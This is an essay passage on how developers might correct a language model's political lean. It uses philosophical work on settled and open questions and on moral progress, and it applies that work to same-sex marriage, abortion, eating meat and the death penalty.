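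Hess calls a question settled when there is broad agreement that a particular answer is well warranted, and "tipping" when it is moving between open and settled. Whether women should vote was an open question in 1900 and is settled now. While a question is tipping, people argue about whether it is settled as well as about the answer. Some of the teachers Hess and McAvoy studied thought they should teach same-sex marriage as a settled question, while opponents of same-sex marriage saw treating it that way as another tactic in the dispute. Questions can also tip back to open. Hess told Kappan that Americans were again debating questions that had seemed settled.

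Her definition combines broad agreement with good warrant, but a view can have one without the other. The case against slavery was well warranted in 1858, before it had broad agreement. Many educated people supported eugenic sterilization in 1927 without good warrant. A developer who follows Hand should look for good warrant and treat agreement as a clue to it.

### How a moral change came about

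Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how anyone can tell whether a change in moral norms is progress without assuming the answer they prefer. She proposes judging the process that led to the change. If people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to trust the new norms. They can learn by reducing their biases, or through "experiments in living", in which they try a new arrangement and find out what it is like.

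Anderson compares this with medicine. A double-blind trial makes a result more reliable, though not certain, by keeping the researchers' hopes from influencing it. She thinks powerful people need a similar correction, because they can make rules that suit themselves and then ignore complaints. In the case of slavery, the correction came largely from people with less power. As she told the Prindle Institute for Ethics, enslaved people escaped, broke tools and left plantations without permission, and every such act showed that they did not accept the rules. They also wrote about what had happened to them, and abolitionists organized petitions and boycotted sugar.

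Buchanan and Powell draw on Anderson's work to list the conditions that make judgments about moral progress more reliable. People need good information, including about how norms affect those who live under them. They should know how people have revised norms before, deliberate without excluding other points of view, and guard against predictable biases.

One such bias comes from inequality. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's example of a letter from a French aristocrat to her daughter. She writes as a loving grandmother, then mentions with approval that the authorities have tortured the leader of a local tax protest to death and hanged thirteen others, all of them her neighbors.

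A developer can apply these standards to any moral view a model has learned by asking whether the people who came to hold it listened to those affected, corrected factual mistakes, and gave up self-serving reasoning. The case against slavery does well on all three counts, while the case for eugenic sterilization does badly. Virginia sterilized Carrie Buck after the Supreme Court's ruling in 1927. Her lawyer was close to the program's supporters and barely defended her. Her daughter, whom officials had also judged mentally deficient, later made her school's honor roll.

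This account simplifies history. The campaign against the British slave trade began in the late 1780s, and the historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces it to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. If losing the war made people receptive to abolition, better arguments alone did not change their minds. But the event that leads people to examine a moral question can differ from the reasons they find for their answer. The developer should therefore care less about what started a moral change than about whether the new view has held up since, as people checked the facts and heard from those affected.

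Anderson's evidence also comes mainly from abolition, where everyone already knows the right answer. A method that fits one clear case may do worse on others, especially when the possible victims can't escape, petition or write.

### Whether this way of judging favors one side

Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, doubts that anyone can judge a process without bringing in their own values. He is criticizing the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who also thinks of progress as learning. Supporters of Donald Trump, he writes, could say that mass immigration was an experiment that failed, and that they learned from it to want less immigration. Fuerstein thinks they are wrong, but says that to explain why, he would have to rely on his own factual and moral views about immigration rather than on anything about how they reached theirs.

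This is a good objection to a word as loose as "learning", but the narrower questions are harder to slant. Researchers can check whether immigrants commit more crime than people born in the country, and in the United States most studies find that they commit less. Researchers can also check whether a sudden rise in arrivals has strained a particular town's schools, and sometimes it has. The town's residents and the immigrants are both affected, and both can complain that policymakers didn't listen. Developers can't tell in advance which party the answers will favor. The same questions count against causes that many progressives once supported, including eugenics and Soviet collective farming, which officials forced on peasants and defended with false reports about harvests.

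These criteria assume that everyone's interests matter. A defender of a hereditary caste system would reject that, so the criteria are not neutral between liberalism in Huemer's broad sense and its rivals. Buchanan and Powell accept a similar circularity when they say that the best place to judge whether human rights are an improvement is a society that already respects them enough for people to show their real abilities. The circularity would be a problem in an argument with an aristocrat, but it matters less in American politics, where both parties claim to count everyone's interests.

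Using inclusion as the test would be much less fair. Buchanan and Powell focus mainly on the growth of what they call inclusivist morality, which rejects limits on moral standing based on race, nationality, species or other group membership. A developer who assumed that the more inclusive answer is always better would have settled much of the debates about national borders and eating meat before hearing any arguments. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, add that the book largely leaves out family, friendship and community. People need these bonds to live well, and the economic forces that helped to spread inclusive values may also have weakened these bonds. A developer can use Buchanan and Powell's conditions for good judgment without adopting inclusion as the measure of progress.

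### Same-sex marriage, abortion and eating meat

The evidence contradicts several arguments against same-sex marriage. Most studies find that children raised by same-sex couples do about as well as other children. A 2024 RAND review of twenty years of legal same-sex marriage found no sign that it had made other couples less likely to marry. The argument that marriage exists for procreation is hard to apply consistently, because every state lets couples marry when they are too old to have children. Some opponents reply that such couples still form the right kind of union, though critics think this reply assumes what it needs to prove. Supporters face a consistency question too, because if love and consent are enough, they need a reason for limiting marriage to two people.

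Philosophers of education disagree about whether same-sex marriage is still an open question, and even about how to frame it. Hand (2013), in *Framing Classroom Discussion of Same‐Sex Marriage*, argues that the state recognizes marriage to promote valuable kinds of intimate relationship, so the case for recognizing same-sex marriage depends on an ethical claim about the value of same-sex relationships. Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, notes that scholars disagree about which framework suits the issue. He wants teachers to direct how students inquire and let the students reach their own conclusions. There is a strong case that reasons have settled the question of legal recognition, but the religious belief that marriage is by nature between a man and a woman does not depend on the claims that the evidence refuted.

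Many people came to support same-sex marriage after a friend or relative came out, which counts in favor of recognizing it. Attitudes toward gay people in general are harder to interpret. In a 2020 Pew survey that the Blog of the APA cites, 94% of people in Sweden and 7% in Nigeria said society should accept homosexuality. Across countries, security, education and access to information predict tolerant values better than religion or region does. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth argues that these conditions help people get science right, so they probably help with morality too. But Hanson used a similar pattern to argue that wealth changes people's values without teaching them anything, so Smyth's argument gives the tolerant view some support, but less than the arguments about marriage itself do.

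Some people on each side of the abortion debate have made false factual claims. Abortion does not cause breast cancer, despite what some opponents have claimed, and an embryo is a distinct living organism, though some supporters say it is simply a part of the woman's body. These facts don't show how much an embryo matters morally. Both sides also face challenges about consistency. People who think that embryos are persons have to say what they think of fertility clinics that discard them, and people who think that only self-aware beings have a right to life have to say whether newborn babies have one. Thoughtful people have answers to these challenges, so the morality of abortion is an open question by Hand's criterion.

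How opinion changed is little help in judging abortion. Male legislators once wrote abortion laws without hearing from women, which is a reason to distrust those laws. But opponents of abortion say that the fetus is the one who goes unheard, and the two sides disagree about whether a fetus is someone who can be wronged.

Eating meat is a useful test because most Democrats and most Republicans do it, so a developer who equalized partisan stances would never address it. There is strong evidence that mammals and birds feel pain, and that most adults can stay healthy without meat. Few Americans would tolerate someone keeping a dog the way many farms keep pigs, and it is hard to find a difference between the animals that would justify treating them so differently. Someone could resolve the inconsistency by accepting the same treatment of dogs, or by buying meat only from farms that treat animals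 well.

People formed their views about eating meat under conditions that make good judgment hard. Nearly everyone who judges the question benefits from the practice, and the animals can't argue their case. That should make meat eaters less confident that eating meat is acceptable, but it doesn't show that it's wrong.

| Standard | Same-sex marriage | Abortion | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Refutes several arguments against legal recognition | Refutes some claims on each side | Refutes the claim that farm animals don't feel pain |
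| Consistency | Weakens the argument from procreation, and requires supporters to explain the limit of two | Challenges both sides | Counts against treating pigs in ways people would condemn for dogs |
| Hand's criterion | Disputed, with a strong case that legal recognition is settled | Open | Open, though the wrongness of pointless cruelty is settled |
| How the view came about | Favors recognition | No verdict, because the sides disagree about who is affected | Gives reason to doubt the majority view, but no verdict |

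### A rule for repairing a model

These results suggest that a developer should treat different parts of a political lean differently:

1. Correct false claims and unequal treatment, whichever side they help.
2. Where reasonable people divide over values, change the model's answers so that they present the positions fairly, and leave its judgment open to argument.
3. Where reasons have settled a question, leave the lean alone.

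The corrections come first because one side's false claims can make a settled question look open. They are also the easiest to defend, since a critic from either party can check a claim about tariffs or compare two answers without trusting the developer's moral views.

No one has shown that the model's lean on open questions of value is an error, so pushing its judgment toward the middle could make it worse as easily as better. A developer still has good reason to keep the model's answers from pressing one verdict on millions of people who can reasonably disagree with it. But the model should be able to reach a verdict and revise it for a good reason, so the developer should not train it to find every position equally convincing.

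For settled questions, equal standing would introduce an error that was not there before.

On the death penalty, the developer would first check what the model says about deterrence. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether executions raise the murder rate, lower it or have no effect. A model therefore overstates the evidence if it says that executions deter murder or that research has proved they don't. The developer would next check that the model gives a wrongful conviction the same weight whether the prisoner is Black or white. Then it would train the model to present the remaining dispute, about what murderers deserve and what risks a state may take, without volunteering a verdict. If the model still opposed executions when a user asked it to reason to a conclusion, the developer would not try to change that.

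Under such a standard, the developer would also correct the hypothetical model that gave left-coded answers to 70 of 100 questions differently, without reversing any answers to reach a target. The developer would keep its 30 factual answers, since all of them were correct. Suppose that reasons settle 10 of the 70 value questions and the model is right about those. The developer would keep those 10 answers too, and teach the model to present both sides of the other 60.

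People can disagree about what the model should do when a user asks for its own view. Warnick and Smith recommend soft-directive teaching, in which a teacher says which position seems most reasonable, gives the reasons, and encourages students to think about why it might be wrong. A model could do the same. Hess told Kappan that she and her team saw no evidence that students adopted the views their teachers shared, which is somewhat reassuring. Students did dislike teachers who pressed a view on them. But those students were 17 or 18, and they had other teachers with other opinions. One model may give the same opinion to a hundred million people, so it has more reason than a teacher to hold back.

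### Who would apply the rule

The developer's staff would do most of the work, because they write the model's specification, choose its training examples and build the tests. Governments that buy models could check the results, and outside researchers could look for false claims and double standards. But someone at the company would have to decide which questions have been settled by reasons, and the rule is easiest to abuse at that step.

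The staff could treat a question as settled too early because everyone they work with agrees about it. They could reopen a question that should stay settled because an important customer or a government official is angry. They could call an awkward finding, such as racial disparities in sentencing, a matter of opinion. They could also miss a wrong that hardly anyone has noticed, because no critic would be complaining about it.

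If the model treats an open question as settled, users may never see the better argument. Treating a settled question as open still lets them see the right answer, but it makes a bad answer look respectable and prolongs the harm to people who are being wronged in the meantime. When the staff are unsure whether a question is settled, presenting the competing answers fairly is usually safer, except where someone could suffer serious harm while readers make up their minds.

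A company can make both mistakes less likely by putting its reasons in writing. For every question it treats as settled, it could publish the factual claims it relies on, the best objection, and its answer to that objection. It could then ask people who disagree, and people the issue affects, to challenge all three, and it should reopen the question if they find something it can't answer. This process would not have made a developer in Charleston in 1858 condemn slavery, since he might have consulted every professor in the city and concluded that reasons had settled the matter in slavery's favor. But he would have had to explain publicly, to readers including Frederick Douglass, why so many enslaved people were running away.
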